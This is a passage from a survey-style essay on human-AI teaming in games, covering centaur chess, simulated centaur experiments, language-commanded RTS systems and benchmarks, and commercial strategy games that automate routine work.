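The 67% and 89% draw rates come from games that lasted a few hours at most. Correspondence players have far more time to avoid mistakes, so their games should end in draws at least as often when both sides use good engines. A round robin of 17 players has 136 games. If 89% are draws, only about 15 have a winner, fewer than one per player, and a single win may decide the title.

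Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. If so, a team can win only when its opponent errs. Against an opponent whose engine never errs, a brilliant human partner gains nothing and could have the same record as someone who copies every move from their own engine.

The Algorithmic Bridge described "draw-death" as the most likely outcome by 2020 and attributed the draws between engines and centaurs to human contributions being zero. But the draws are equally consistent with a small human contribution that couldn't change the result because the opponents played so accurately. The difference hardly matters to someone trying to win a tournament, but it does matter for learning whether people still understand something about chess that engines miss.

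### A simulated centaur

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) avoided the problem of draws in their experiment by using much weaker programs. They also separated forming an opinion about the best move from judging whether to trust that opinion or the engine's, two jobs that a human centaur does at once.

Shoresh and Loewenstein paired two chess programs, Maia and Leela. Maia's developers trained it only on human games, and it matches human players' moves more than half the time. The version used in the pairing plays like someone rated 1900, a strong club player. Leela learned only by playing itself and has a style that people find alien. Neither program looked ahead from the current position when choosing a move.

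At every turn, both programs proposed a move. If they agreed, the team played it. If they disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between the two moves. This is the design of Althöfer's Dreihirn, except that one adviser imitates a human and a program replaces the person who chose. The team played Stockfish from 500 opening positions, once with each colour, for 1,000 games. A score of 1 would mean winning all of them.

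In the main experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong and the opponent was Stockfish 11 searching only one half-move ahead. The researchers tried several managers:

| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Expert manager, shallow search | 0.48 |
| Expert manager, best result with deeper search | 0.50 |
| Trained manager | 0.54 |
| Oracle | 0.80 |

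A manager that chose at random scored between the two players' own results, so mixing two styles was not enough to produce synergy. The expert manager, a newer version of Stockfish, evaluated both proposed moves and picked the better one. This did produce synergy, raising the team's score well above Maia's. Letting the manager search deeper hardly improved the team's score, even though at a depth of 15 it would have scored 0.94 playing its own moves.

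The researchers attribute this to the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of experts to overlook what others don't know. The expert evaluates a move as though it will play the rest of the game itself. A sharp sacrifice may win if the next ten moves are all accurate, but the expert must hand the position back to Maia and Leela, which may not find them. In that case, a duller move that they can follow up correctly would be better.

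The trained manager learned from game results instead. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed, the researchers played the game out from each proposed move, with the current version of the manager making the later choices. They used the outcomes to train the next version, then repeated the process. The manager received only the position, not the two proposed moves, so it had to learn whose move to choose in each kind of position. Its score of 0.54 is about 100 rating points better than Maia's.

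Shoresh and Loewenstein then examined the manager's attention. It had learned something about chess, because it attended more to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to safe ones. But it attended no more to the squares of the moves that Maia and Leela were about to propose than to those of random legal moves, so it was apparently not comparing the quality of the two moves. No single feature of the position explained its choices either, though it chose Maia slightly more often later in the game and when the opponent had fewer legal moves. A simpler manager, trained to choose only by adding up such features, chose the same partner every time, which is equivalent to always copying the engine.

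The oracle shows how much better the choices could have been. For each disagreement, it played out both moves against the actual opponent, with the stronger partner making the rest of the team's moves, and chose the one with the better result. No real player could do this, because it requires knowing exactly how the opponent will reply. Some of the oracle's score therefore comes from leading a predictable opponent into mistakes. Freestyle teams did a little of this, though never with certainty, when they prepared for a particular engine's weaknesses.

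The researchers then replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions, kept Maia the same, and strengthened the opponent to match Leela. All the managers did worse as the partners became more unequal. With the first stronger version, the expert and the trained manager both still outperformed Leela playing alone, the expert by more. With the next two, neither did. Only the oracle still made a considerable gain, choosing Maia's move only occasionally.

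This suggests why human help may fade even while a human could, in principle, still improve on the engine's play. A manager has to recognise the few important positions in which the weaker partner has the better move among the many in which the stronger partner is right, and choosing the weaker partner even slightly too often cancels the gain. A human centaur with a modern engine faces the same problem, with a much larger gap in strength than in any of these experiments.

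No humans took part, and real centaurs do more than choose between two moves. They can ask for more analysis, compare several engines and prepare openings. The programs also played without searching ahead, so they made much larger and more frequent mistakes than a tournament engine. Each manager had learned to deal with particular partners and a particular opponent. The experiment is better evidence of how hard it is to choose between unequal partners than of how much a person could add to Stockfish today.

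Shoresh and Loewenstein also infer that a centaur who knew no chess would probably fail, because their successful manager had picked up some chess. This fits the results of Krakowski and colleagues if a centaur needs only a little chess knowledge, as the expert manager's scores also suggest.

### Chess as a forecast

People have often used the history of centaurs to predict what will happen to other kinds of work. Cowen imagined someone who helps a computer read medical scans and adds value for thirteen years, needing more time each year to improve on it, until one day they add nothing. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied the same history to programming. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* (2026) summarises a podcast on which he said that people and AI together now do better at software engineering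 than either alone, but that this phase may be "very brief". He said that 15 to 20 years ago a human checking an AI's chess moves could beat an AI or a human playing alone, but that machines no longer need this help.

The dates fit the freestyle tournaments, though "checking" understates what the winners did. The games of 2014 and 2017 also show the teams' advantage shrinking gradually to near-equality, with no point at which engines clearly overtook them. On that evidence, the human stops helping sooner in fast games than in games with plenty of time.

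Norswap, a LessWrong reader of Branwen's argument, objected to any such forecast because chess, unlike most human work, has few options and no hidden information. Branwen replied that Cowen and Kasparov had been happy to generalise from chess when the lesson was encouraging. This is a fair complaint about Cowen and Kasparov, but it doesn't show that the discouraging lesson generalises any better.

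Ciancarini and Pareschi expect useful human help to shift, as machines improve, from individual decisions to work such as setting objectives and handling exceptions. Chess leaves less room for this than most work, because the rules fix the objective. The remaining jobs are choosing the engine, providing the computer and maintaining the opening book. In 2017, people also did these jobs for the entries that played without human help.

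## Programs that carry out a player's spoken or written orders, 2019 to 2026

A chess engine leaves its human partner little to decide, because it recommends the move itself. Researchers working on real-time strategy games have instead tried letting a person decide what to do and say so in ordinary words, while a program works out which units should do it and how. AlphaStar had controlled armies very well without a person directing it, but a program that takes orders also has to interpret them and act on them while they still make sense.

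### Two people, one army

Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, began by observing how people divided the work. At Facebook AI Research, they developed MiniRTS, a small real-time strategy game on a 32-by-32 grid. Spearmen are effective against cavalry, cavalry against swordsmen, and swordsmen against spearmen, so the choice of army matters more than skill in controlling individual units.

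They then recruited people to play in pairs against scripted opponents. In each pair, an instructor planned the game and typed orders but could not control the units. An executor controlled the units with a mouse. The researchers told executors to carry out the orders even if it meant losing. Both players saw the same part of the map. The instructor could pause the game to think, and the executor could ask for a new order or an explanation.

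The pairs played 5,392 games and won 58.6% of them. Instructors issued 76,045 orders, about two thirds of them unique. An average game lasted 16 minutes and contained 14 orders, each of which led to about seven actions. The most common order was "Attack", but many depended on what the pair had just done, such as telling the executor to make two more cavalry and send them to join "the other ones". Some were conditional, such as "If attacked retreat south."

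Hu and colleagues trained one neural network to imitate the instructors and another to imitate the executors. The first network wrote orders in English and the second carried them out. The pair played against a network trained on the same games to imitate the executors' actions without reading any orders. The pair won 57.9% of the games, lost 30.5% and drew the rest.

Much of this advantage came from the wording of the orders. The program won 49.6% of its games when the executor network treated each order as an arbitrary code, unrelated to the others. It won 54.2% when the network used the words but ignored their sequence. Without the sequence, the network could not distinguish attacking the dragon with the archer from attacking the archer with the dragon. The program won 47.8% when it had only 50 orders to choose from, about ten points less than with 500.

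These results show that ordinary language is a good way to represent a plan. They are weaker evidence of how well a person could command such a program, because in the tests networks both gave and carried out the orders. The executor network sometimes acted without an order, and the instructor network sometimes ordered an attack with units it did not have.

### Obeying a bad order

Xu, Wang and Wu (2022), in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, again had people give the orders in MiniRTS. They wanted a program that both played well and followed orders, but the usual training methods each achieved only one of these goals. A program that copies human executors also copies their mistakes, such as shooting at a healthy enemy when a nearly dead one is beside it. A program that learns by trial and error, with victory as its only reward, tends to ignore its orders, because many of them make winning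 harder.

The program's training alternates between two phases. In the first, it plays without orders and learns to win. In the second, it studies the human games, with the orders attached, along with its own victories. The researchers expected the skill from the first phase to improve how the program carried out orders in the second. Thirty volunteers then commanded programs trained in different ways. They judged this one the most obedient and won much more often with it than with the others.

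In one example from the paper, only a few enemy units are left and an attack would win the game, but the commander orders a retreat. Xu and colleagues want the program to retreat, even if the commander has misjudged the position. A program that quietly replaced bad orders with good ones would turn the player into a spectator, which is what players of Master of Orion III complained about.

A program can also take the commander's place. *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, sends a MiniRTS executor orders about which units to build during the game. The executor started from the network that Xu and colleagues had trained. The system won nearly as often as that network did with ideal orders.

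### Talking to StarCraft II

*Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to StarCraft II and let the player give orders by voice. The system uses a behaviour tree, a set of hand-written rules that a program checks in a fixed order, acting on the first one that applies. A simple tree might defend any base under attack, otherwise train a worker if there is money for one, and otherwise send idle soldiers to the front. The tree issues all the automatic commands, and the language model only chooses the tree's plan and changes its settings.

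Before the match, the player discusses strategy with the language model, which recommends one of several ready-made plans. The player can accept it or ask for another. During the match, the tree follows the current plan until the player speaks. Speech-recognition software turns the words into text, and another component writes a short summary of the state of the match. The language model receives both and proposes a change, which a synthetic voice reads aloud. If the player approves, the system adjusts the tree. The mouse and keyboard still work, so the player can steer a battle by hand while the tree runs the economy.

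In the published example, a Zerg player facing a Protoss opponent first asks how to counter heavily armoured units. The model recommends roaches and hydralisks, which are ground units, as a balance between toughness and damage. Later the player says, "I want to play a sky army style", and the model suggests changing to mutalisks and corruptors, which fly. The player then asks whether to produce some ground troops as well. The model recommends a small ground force to help against Protoss ground units, and the player goes on to win the game.

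The player made the two later decisions, and the program accepted both. Nothing in the published exchange suggests that the model considered the drawbacks of switching armies mid-match, which a human adviser might have raised. These drawbacks can be serious in StarCraft because new kinds of unit need new buildings.

Ma and colleagues tested the system on twelve people: four novices with under 50 hours of play, four intermediate players, and four experts who had reached Grandmaster. Each played six games as Zerg against the game's built-in Protoss opponent at its "Very Hard" level, three with the assistant and three without. The scores in the table are ratings from 1 to 5. The players rated the assistant's helpfulness, and the research team rated how accurately it followed instructions.

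| Players | Won without assistant | Won with assistant | Followed instructions | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Intermediate | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Expert | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The novices' improvement is probably real, since two equally good sides would rarely split five wins this way. The intermediate players won only two more games, which could easily be luck. The experts won every game with or without help, so the opponent was too weak to show whether the assistant made a difference to them. The assistant's low score for following the experts' instructions is more informative. Ma and colleagues suggest that expert strategies were too sophisticated for it. A behaviour tree can only do what its designers wrote into it, and a Grandmaster is more likely than a beginner to ask for something they left out.

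The study had no games in which the assistant played alone, so it measured augmentation, the gain over the unaided human, but not synergy. The tree can build an economy and attack by itself, and it might have won five games in twelve without the novices saying anything. If so, they contributed nothing to the improvement. The researchers also describe the assistant as a way to develop skill, but they did not test whether the novices played better afterwards without it. They claim that it particularly helps people with disabilities, but the study does not support this because it grouped participants only by experience.

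### A thousand soldiers at once

Giving orders in words should help most when there are too many units to select by hand. In *Harnessing Language for Coordination*, Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2024) built a battle game and a system called HIVE that lets one person command hundreds or thousands of soldiers entirely by writing to a language model. The work came from the IT University of Copenhagen and armasuisse, a Swiss defence research office, and appeared in a journal in 2025.

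The language model turns the player's message into a plan of numbered steps. Each step gives each group of soldiers involved a destination and one of five behaviours. Archers, for instance, can back away from nearby enemies, shoot when they can and otherwise walk to their destination. A step also has an objective, such as reaching a position or killing certain enemies, and it can wait for earlier steps to finish. The player can therefore order two groups to get into position and attack only when both have arrived. Once the plan is running, each soldier follows its behaviour tree and reacts to what it can see.

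In one scenario the player has 350 spearmen and 350 archers and must stop 900 enemies from reaching a camp on an island. The player asks for the army to be split across all the bridges, with archers and close-range troops on each. The model's reply miscounts the nine bridges as ten, five on one river and four on the other. The error does not affect its plan, which divides the army into nine groups of about 39 spearmen and 39 archers, places the archers just behind the spearmen, and wins.

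Anne and colleagues tested six language models on five tasks. For each task they wrote ten versions of the order with the same meaning, changing "Make a plan" to "Design a plan", or "North" to "Top". The table shows how many versions led to victory for the three models whose results varied most.

| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread 1,000 soldiers across a field, archers at the back | 2 | 0 | 0 |
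| Send each type of soldier against the type it beats | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow a route of markers placed on the map | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Follow a route described in words, hiding in forests | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Guard every bridge | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Total out of 50 | 19 | 12 | 9 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku also won nine, GPT-4o mini won three, and the small open model Llama 3 won none, mostly because its plans broke the rules of the planning language. All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. The sensitivity to wording is more troubling, because a player can't learn to give good orders if orders that mean the same thing have different results. Replacing one word with a synonym could turn a victory into a defeat, even though the enemy behaved the same way each time and the researchers had set most of the models to give their most likely answer.

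The researchers also asked the two best models to find a winning strategy by themselves. Both models no longer won the first and fourth tasks, and they did worse overall. Human direction therefore improved on the program alone, a comparison missing from the StarCraft II study. But Anne and colleagues had prepared the orders for maps they had designed, and a player new to a map might give worse ones. Players can also send new orders during the battle, but the researchers did not test this, so the results cover only the plan made before the fighting began.

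The researchers normally gave the models a written list of coordinates for every river, forest and bridge. The models performed worse when given a picture of the map instead, even with a grid drawn over it. Someone therefore has to describe the map in text before a player can say "hold the bridges" and expect the right result.

### Testing the commander

By 2026, researchers had begun testing language models as commanders. *From Winning to Understanding* (2026) tests them in Red Alert, a 1996 Command & Conquer game. In 30-minute matches, each model issues a limited number of broad orders, and a fixed program carries them out the same way for all models.

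The benchmark scores how well models play and how well they follow instructions separately. It measures playing strength against computer opponents with different styles and in matches between models. To test instruction-following, it gives the models standard human instructions, such as to "surround the enemy" or keep fragile units at the back. None of the six models tested was best at everything, and a model could follow instructions precisely yet play badly against an opponent that adapted. A player who chooses an assistant by number of wins might therefore pick one that follows orders poorly.

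*RTSGameBench* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in Beyond All Reason, a game whose units choose their own targets and routes. The commander decides what to build, organises units into groups, and sends each group to a point on the map. In full games the commander gives new orders once per minute of game time, and the game pauses while the commander thinks. Models and people used the same interface under the same rules, so neither could gain by clicking faster.

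Eight models played 30 games in each setting, and people played ten. The table gives the share of games that people and the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, won against built-in opponents.

| Type of game | Model, easiest | People, easiest | Model, hardest | People, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One against one | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Two against two | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Three against four | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
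| Four players, each alone | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

People were clearly better commanders than the models, especially when the game involved allies or several enemies. Kim and colleagues also ran shorter games that each emphasised one kind of decision. At the hardest level, people won 70% of the battles fought beside an allied program, and the best model won 13%. The difference was smaller when the commander had to defend several places at once, with people winning 60% and the best model 37%.

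Gemini 3.7 Flash is one of Google's light, fast models, so a larger model might close some of the gap. The opponents were also only those built into the game, and ten games per setting is a small sample. Still, the people who won directed automatic troops through a menu of group orders, so manual skill did not matter. Chess programs have long been better than people at deciding what to do, but people were better at it in this game, at least compared with these eight models, so it makes sense here for a person to command and a program to execute.

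### Orders that do nothing

Measuring how well a program follows orders is harder than measuring how often it wins. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) replaced free language with sixteen named commands in MicroRTS, a small research game. At any moment, one command is in force for each of four subjects: the economy, the type of army, the army's posture and the use of workers. A second program picked the commands, but a person could also read and issue them.

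The game could check whether each command had been carried out, for example by testing whether newly trained soldiers were of the requested type. During training, the executing program earned a larger reward for obeying commands whose success rate was below 80%. By the end, all sixteen commands had success rates between 75% and 100%.

Leenders and colleagues then checked whether the commands had any effect. They froze the program, brought it to the middle of a game, and played on from there twice, once with the standard commands and once with one changed. Orders about the economy and the army worked. The command for heavy units made every new soldier heavy, compared with none under the standard commands. But the command to go on the offensive did not move the army forward, and the command to harass the enemy did not send workers forward. Both of these commands had success rates of 79%.

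The tests for these two commands were too easy to pass. The system issued the offensive command only once an army existed, when the army was usually advancing anyway, so the program could pass without reacting to the command. The harassment command passed its test 15 times out of 22 for a similar reason. A player who pressed a button marked "attack" would see the army attack and conclude that the button worked. The researchers recommend measuring obedience by comparing what the program does under two different orders in the same situation. The benchmark scores for following an instruction may not be based on such a comparison.

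The commands that the program followed had large effects, both good and bad, and an obedient program also carries out its commander's mistakes. Against one opponent, switching from light to heavy units turned eight wins out of eight into eight losses.

Training with commands also made the program stronger. It won 34% of its games against the strongest opponent, while a similar program trained without commands lost 99% of its games against that opponent. A fixed set of commands chosen in advance for each opponent did about as well, so choosing commands during the match does not explain the improvement. The researchers trained each program only once and ran this comparison on a single map, so another run might give a different margin.

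### Delay

A spoken order takes time to say, interpret and carry out. The average MiniRTS order is nine and a half words long and takes almost four seconds to say at 150 words a minute. It led to about seven actions, which would take a StarCraft professional about a second and a half at 300 actions per minute and a casual player seven seconds at 60. By this rough comparison, speaking saves time for slow players but not for fast ones, unless one order covers many more than seven actions, as it did when HIVE's players moved a thousand soldiers.

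The reply takes longer still, since the language models in HIVE needed between a few seconds and several dozen to produce a plan. On the time scales that Ontañón and colleagues estimated for StarCraft, a twenty-second reply is quick enough for a decision to open a second base, but it arrives when most of a battle is over and is too late to save a wounded unit.

Several of these systems avoid the problem by pausing the game or delaying its start. Instructors in MiniRTS could pause, HIVE's battles began only once the plan was ready, and Beyond All Reason paused while the model ran. This allows fair comparisons of judgement, but two people playing each other online can't pause the match whenever one of them speaks.

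In Adaptive Command, the match kept running and the behaviour tree followed the old plan until the player approved a new one. *STRATA* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach in Red Alert by giving strategy, logistics and fighting to three separate language-model agents. The strategist runs slowly and rarely, and while it works out a new plan, the other two keep following its last instructions and respond to what is happening around them. No person takes part, but a human could fill the strategist's role, since it consists of giving broad directions and waiting for others to carry them out.

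The commander can also give orders in advance. In the Beyond All Reason tests, a model could give each group a chain of conditional orders, such as going on to a second destination once it had met a certain condition at the first. When Kim and colleagues removed this ability, the model's share of wins against the mid-level opponent dropped from 0.43 to 0.13. Removing the feature that requested new orders early after important events lowered it only to 0.33. Total Annihilation players had used the Shift key to queue orders in 1997, but those orders ran in a fixed sequence whatever happened.

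### Vague orders

Players leave out of their orders whatever they think is obvious. In the MiniRTS order "Send him to the choke point behind the tower", the player did not specify which unit or tower was meant, or which side of the tower counted as behind it. A human carrying out the order could usually tell from the screen and the last few orders. The network had to do the same, and it won 57.9% of games when it could read the five most recent orders, compared with 52.9% when it could read only the latest.

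Pointing removes some of the ambiguity in an order. Two of HIVE's five tasks used the same map, and in both the player wanted soldiers to slip through forests to the opposite corner. When the player marked the route with letters on the map, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each succeeded nine times out of ten. When the player described a route in words, Claude succeeded four times and GPT-4o three. A player with one free hand might therefore do best by saying what to do and clicking to show where.

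Words such as "attack" and "surround" are harder because many different actions could produce the result they describe, and a program may follow the literal order but miss its purpose. A commander who says "surround the enemy" presumably wants to stop the enemy escaping, and would not want the army stretched so thin that the enemy breaks through. Xu and colleagues handled this by training their program on examples of what human executors did when they heard each order, which works for common orders but gives little guidance on unusual ones.

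### When to ask

The simplest way to clarify a vague order is to ask the player about it. Human executors in MiniRTS could ask questions, but the network that imitated them could not, because its seven kinds of action included building, moving and attacking but no way to send a message. HIVE's language model can ask the player questions in conversation, but in the tests its first reply had to be the plan. Adaptive Command, by contrast, waits for approval of every change, however small or urgent.

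The program should ask the player to clarify some orders but not all, because the harm done by waiting depends on the moment. Suppose that misreading an order would reduce the player's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, and that waiting five seconds for an answer in the middle of a battle would reduce it by 3. The program should then ask only if it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. In a quiet part of the match, when the same wait might reduce the player's chance of winning by only 0.3 points, it should ask if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong.

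To follow this rule, a program needs a good estimate of how likely it is to have misunderstood. HIVE's results suggest that the models of 2024 estimated this poorly, since they wrote confident plans for orders they then failed to carry out. The retreat that Xu and colleagues describe is harder still, because the order is clear and the only doubt is whether the commander has noticed that the game is nearly won. A good human deputy would start withdrawing the troops at once while telling the commander that only a few enemies were left.

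## Delegation in recent strategy games and proposed assistants

Since 2024, several studios have announced or released games that automate work StarCraft players do by hand. Players control most of these games with a mouse and ordinary commands, though a few accept instructions in sentences. Unlike the research systems, these games also have to attract players.

### Armies that reinforce themselves

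Stardock published Oxide Games' Ashes of the Singularity II on 10 November 2026. The game follows the tradition of Total Annihilation and Supreme Commander. In GamesBeat's *Ashes of the Singularity II debuts in 2026*, Stardock's chief executive, Brad Wardell, described commanders that could carry out an order such as taking a hill. The commander would choose its units, set up artillery in a protected place, and position tanks and infantry before advancing. The player could override it with direct commands. Wardell wanted players to see their strategy play out "rather than see how fast I can click on stuff". His team was also considering giving commanders personalities, so that one might try a foolish charge uphill.

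The developers' later journals describe a more modest helper. According to *Ashes II Dev Journal 10 Armies*, every new unit joins an "Army", a group the player selects and orders as if it were a single unit. The program moves the Army to the destination and arranges it in a formation that suits the terrain. If enemies attack, units just out of range move up to help. The journal calls this "modest self-defense" and tells players they should still move units to better positions by hand. Players can also split an Army, merge two, or pull a few units out of a fight while the rest continue.

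The program saves the most work on reinforcements. *Ashes II Dev Journal #5* estimates that a typical midgame battle destroys nearly a hundred units. Replacing a hundred marines in the original StarCraft takes about 200 actions, or more than three minutes' work for a player at 60 APM, who must then send them to the front. In Ashes II the player asks for reinforcements for an Army, and the new units join it wherever it is. The player can also have the Army replace its losses automatically from the nearest factories. The economy also needs no workers. When the player captures a region, drones stationed there build whatever the player places.

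The player still decides where to put the factories, and a factory near the front replaces losses sooner. The player also chooses between heavy and fast units, places defences against raids and adapts to what the opponent recruits, according to the journal. *Ashes II Video Blog* explains that, after feedback on a demo, the developers made Armies automatically put tough, short-range units in front and artillery behind, and let the player turn an Army to face a threat.

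Reviewers liked the arrangement. Output Lag's *Ashes of the Singularity II Review* (2026), based only on the campaign against the computer, gave the game 8 out of 10 and found that the challenge had moved to choosing territory and judging when to commit more forces. Stefan L (2026), in *Ashes of the Singularity II Review*, called the Army system "a great twist" but found that once a battle tipped one way, the losing side's position was hard to save. If two armies were evenly matched, the player with the better economy could build another and attack from the flank. He concluded that less emphasis on APM did not change the fundamentals of the genre. Automatic reinforcement may make such collapses worse, because it can keep sending units into a lost battle until the player notices, as Supreme Commander's ferries kept flying over new enemy guns.

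### Battle Aces and the removal of base work

David Kim, who worked on Blizzard's 2015 attempt to automate StarCraft II's routine tasks, left the company and led development of Battle Aces at Uncapped Games. In Digital Trends' *Battle Aces was born from a rejected StarCraft 2 expansion pitch*, he recalled that the team seriously considered a game without "tedious clicks" while making Legacy of the Void, but decided against changing StarCraft II so much in its last expansion. He then spent about six months at Blizzard prototyping a new game, which the company cancelled.

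Battle Aces had no workers to order, no supply depots and no production buildings to manage. New bases appeared at the nearest free site. The player chose a "deck" of eight units before a match, and during it decided when to invest in technology, what to build and where to fight. Small units beat units designed to kill big ones, which beat big units, which beat units with splash damage, which beat small units. Matches lasted at most ten minutes.

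Players could not take back the base work, because the game no longer included it. They still controlled their armies directly, so the game's rules automated the base work and players delegated nothing in battle. Kim argued that the remaining choices still left room for strategy. In PC Gamer's *Blizzard veteran David Kim's strategy comeback with Battle Aces is 'very personal'*, he gave the example of an opponent saving up for the Katbus, a powerful airship. A player without a good answer to it could attack with cheaper units before it arrived. The magazine's writer enjoyed the fights but wondered whether players would have to adapt more between matches, by changing their decks, than during them.

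StarCraft players made a harsher version of this criticism. In the Team Liquid thread *Battle Aces/David Kim RTS Megathread*, Fango wrote in June 2024 that Kim had removed routine work to make room for strategy but had left less strategy than almost any other RTS game has. StarCraft players choose where to put buildings, when to stop making workers and how much to spend on scouting, and Battle Aces dropped or simplified these decisions along with the clicks. Fango called it a "micro arena game" but thought it looked fun. Another player added that the faster player would still win, since all the clicks now went into fighting, and that a slow but cunning player had better chances in a traditional game. This objection is stronger than the usual defence of manual work, because the player accepted that speed is a poor test of strategy and argued that the new design tests speed more.

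Others disagreed. One asked why people were so attached to building workers and, after playing the game, described it as more focused on raids than StarCraft or Stormgate. Most of the thread's early judgements were based on videos, so they are weak evidence about how the game played over hundreds of matches.

Uncapped Games ended development of *Battle Aces* in May 2025, less than a year after revealing it and before many people had played it. Gematsu's *Battle Aces canceled* (2025) reproduces the studio's statement that the returns from early testing "were not strong enough to support continued development". The studio did not say whether it meant too few players, too little money or people who stopped playing after a few matches, so the cancellation doesn't show that players missed the base work.

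### Stormgate's optional helper

Stormgate, by Frost Giant Studios, instead kept the chores. Former Blizzard developers founded the studio. Its chief executive, Tim Morten, said in PC Gamer's *Stormgate developers say they want to lower the RTS skill floor* that the game kept "the high skill gameplay that has been the heart of RTS" while making it easier for new players to start. One aid for new players was BuddyBot, a program that ran the economy and built the base for players in cooperative matches. A "quick macro" panel and automatic control groups also reduced the number of clicks.

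According to But Why Tho, BuddyBot's tasks ranged from producing workers to researching abilities, and players could choose which to hand over. A beginner could therefore start by controlling only the army, take over worker production after a few matches, and eventually switch the program off. Sports Illustrated's *Stormgate preview* noted that BuddyBot did its work less well than an experienced player would. This weakness is useful because it gives improving players a reason to take each task back and skilled players no reason to use the program. Cooperative play also avoids any question of fairness, since the opponents are computers.

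Stormgate reached early access in 2024 to what Allsop (2025) called a decidedly mixed reception. Players thought it had come out too soon, and criticised its unfinished look and the low production quality of the campaign's cutscenes. By early 2025, PC Gamer described it as one of several new RTS games that had struggled to attract many players. Frost Giant launched the first campaign in August 2025. None of these complaints concerned BuddyBot, and nobody has published figures on how many players used it or whether it kept beginners playing.

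Battle Aces removed the routine work and Stormgate made it optional, and both had trouble finding an audience. The most likely explanation is that new competitive RTS games are hard to sell, whether or not they automate routine work.

### Typing orders in ARBO

ARBO: Arena Tactics, by the Toronto studio ReBlink, is an auto-battler, a type of game in which the player assembles a team that then fights by itself. Players of most auto-battlers can do little once the fight begins. ARBO lets them type instructions, such as "move behind the rock and defend our healer", to a language model, which carries them out during the battle. This gives players more control than the genre normally allows, whereas an RTS player who gives typed orders to an assistant gives up some control in exchange for help.

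The founder, Arunan Sri, described the rules of the partnership in GamesBeat's *ReBlink unveils ARBO*. The program follows clear commands and uses its own reasoning to fill gaps in incomplete ones, which sometimes produces "moments of dissension". Between matches, the player builds a deck of Protocol Cards, which set traits such as caution or aggression and so give the player some influence over how the gaps are filled. Players who want to make every move themselves can use a fully manual mode.

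As a "co-player", Sri's term for it, the program can act in ways the player did not expect. The player then has to work out whether the order was vague, the cards pushed the program that way, or the model misread the sentence. The cards only partly solve this problem, and misreading is a real possibility, given how sensitive HIVE's models were to wording. ReBlink released a free demo on the day the article appeared, so the article contains only the studio's account and no evidence of how players got on with the program.

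### Spoken orders in a shooter

Tencent, a Chinese games company, has better evidence from outside the strategy genre. *F.A.C.U.L* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion that takes spoken orders in Arena Breakout: Infinite, a first-person shooter in which small squads fight over buildings and loot. Players of such games usually command computer teammates through a wheel of fixed orders such as "attack" or "retreat", which doesn't let them say "clear the second floor" or "take cover behind that tree".

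Software first turns the player's speech into text. A small language model then splits the sentence into separate orders and identifies the action and the object in each. If the model's confidence is high, the game carries out the orders. Otherwise, a larger model writes a short program using ready-made functions such as moving, throwing or opening a door. This lets it handle an order like "I'll open the door, Echo 2, frag the room", in which the companion has to wait for the door to open before throwing the grenade.

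The split works only if the small model's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong. Wei and colleagues trained it partly on orders outside its 25 categories, and for those orders rewarded it for spreading its probability evenly over the answers instead of settling on one. They tested the models on 2,550 orders from 100 game sessions.

| Who interprets the order | Correct | Orders handled per second | Delay |
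|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 74.9% | 1,672 | 412 ms |
| Larger model alone | 90.8% | 245 | 392 ms |
| Small model, passing on doubtful orders | 88.6% | 813 | 470 ms |

The small model handed off 402 orders, about one in six. Because this corrected a net 349 mistakes, the small model must have been wrong on at least 87% of them. Its high confidence was a less reliable sign that it was right. The combination still got about 291 orders wrong, and the small model had treated at least 238 of these as clear. A companion that asked the player about every order it found doubtful would therefore still make most of these mistakes without asking.

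The table also shows that the split did not make replies faster. However, it lets the same computers serve more than three times as many players as with the larger model alone.

A separate component finds the object the player means. It compares the player's words with labels and pictures of everything nearby, then considers distance and direction, so that "the red truck" means the one in front of the player rather than a better match far away. With this component, the whole system took the correct action 87.2% of the time and responded in about 0.6 seconds. At about 25 orders a session, that is about three mistakes per session. HIVE's models took much longer to reply, but they were planning for hundreds of soldiers, while a squad companion usually has only one thing to do.

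Wei and colleagues also asked 24 players to compare the companion with a randomly matched human teammate, the command wheel and playing alone. The players rated the companion and the human teammate as the most enjoyable and the most helpful for winning. They preferred the companion for carrying out orders accurately and for casual play, and mostly ranked the command wheel last. But the researchers had chosen frequent players who had already used the companion, which probably favoured it, and they collected opinions rather than match results. The study therefore shows that these players preferred giving orders in words to picking them from a wheel, but not whether doing so helped them win.

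### Bots that choose where to fight

In the designs so far, the person sets the objective. Peché, Matveev and colleagues (2026) let the program set it in *Strategic and Robust Task Allocation for Combat Objectives in Adversarial Multi-Agent Environments*. Most of them work for Wargaming, the company behind World of Tanks: HEAT, in which teams of ten vehicles fight over three to five bases. Bots fill places that players have left empty or abandoned, so a team may have one to ten bots.

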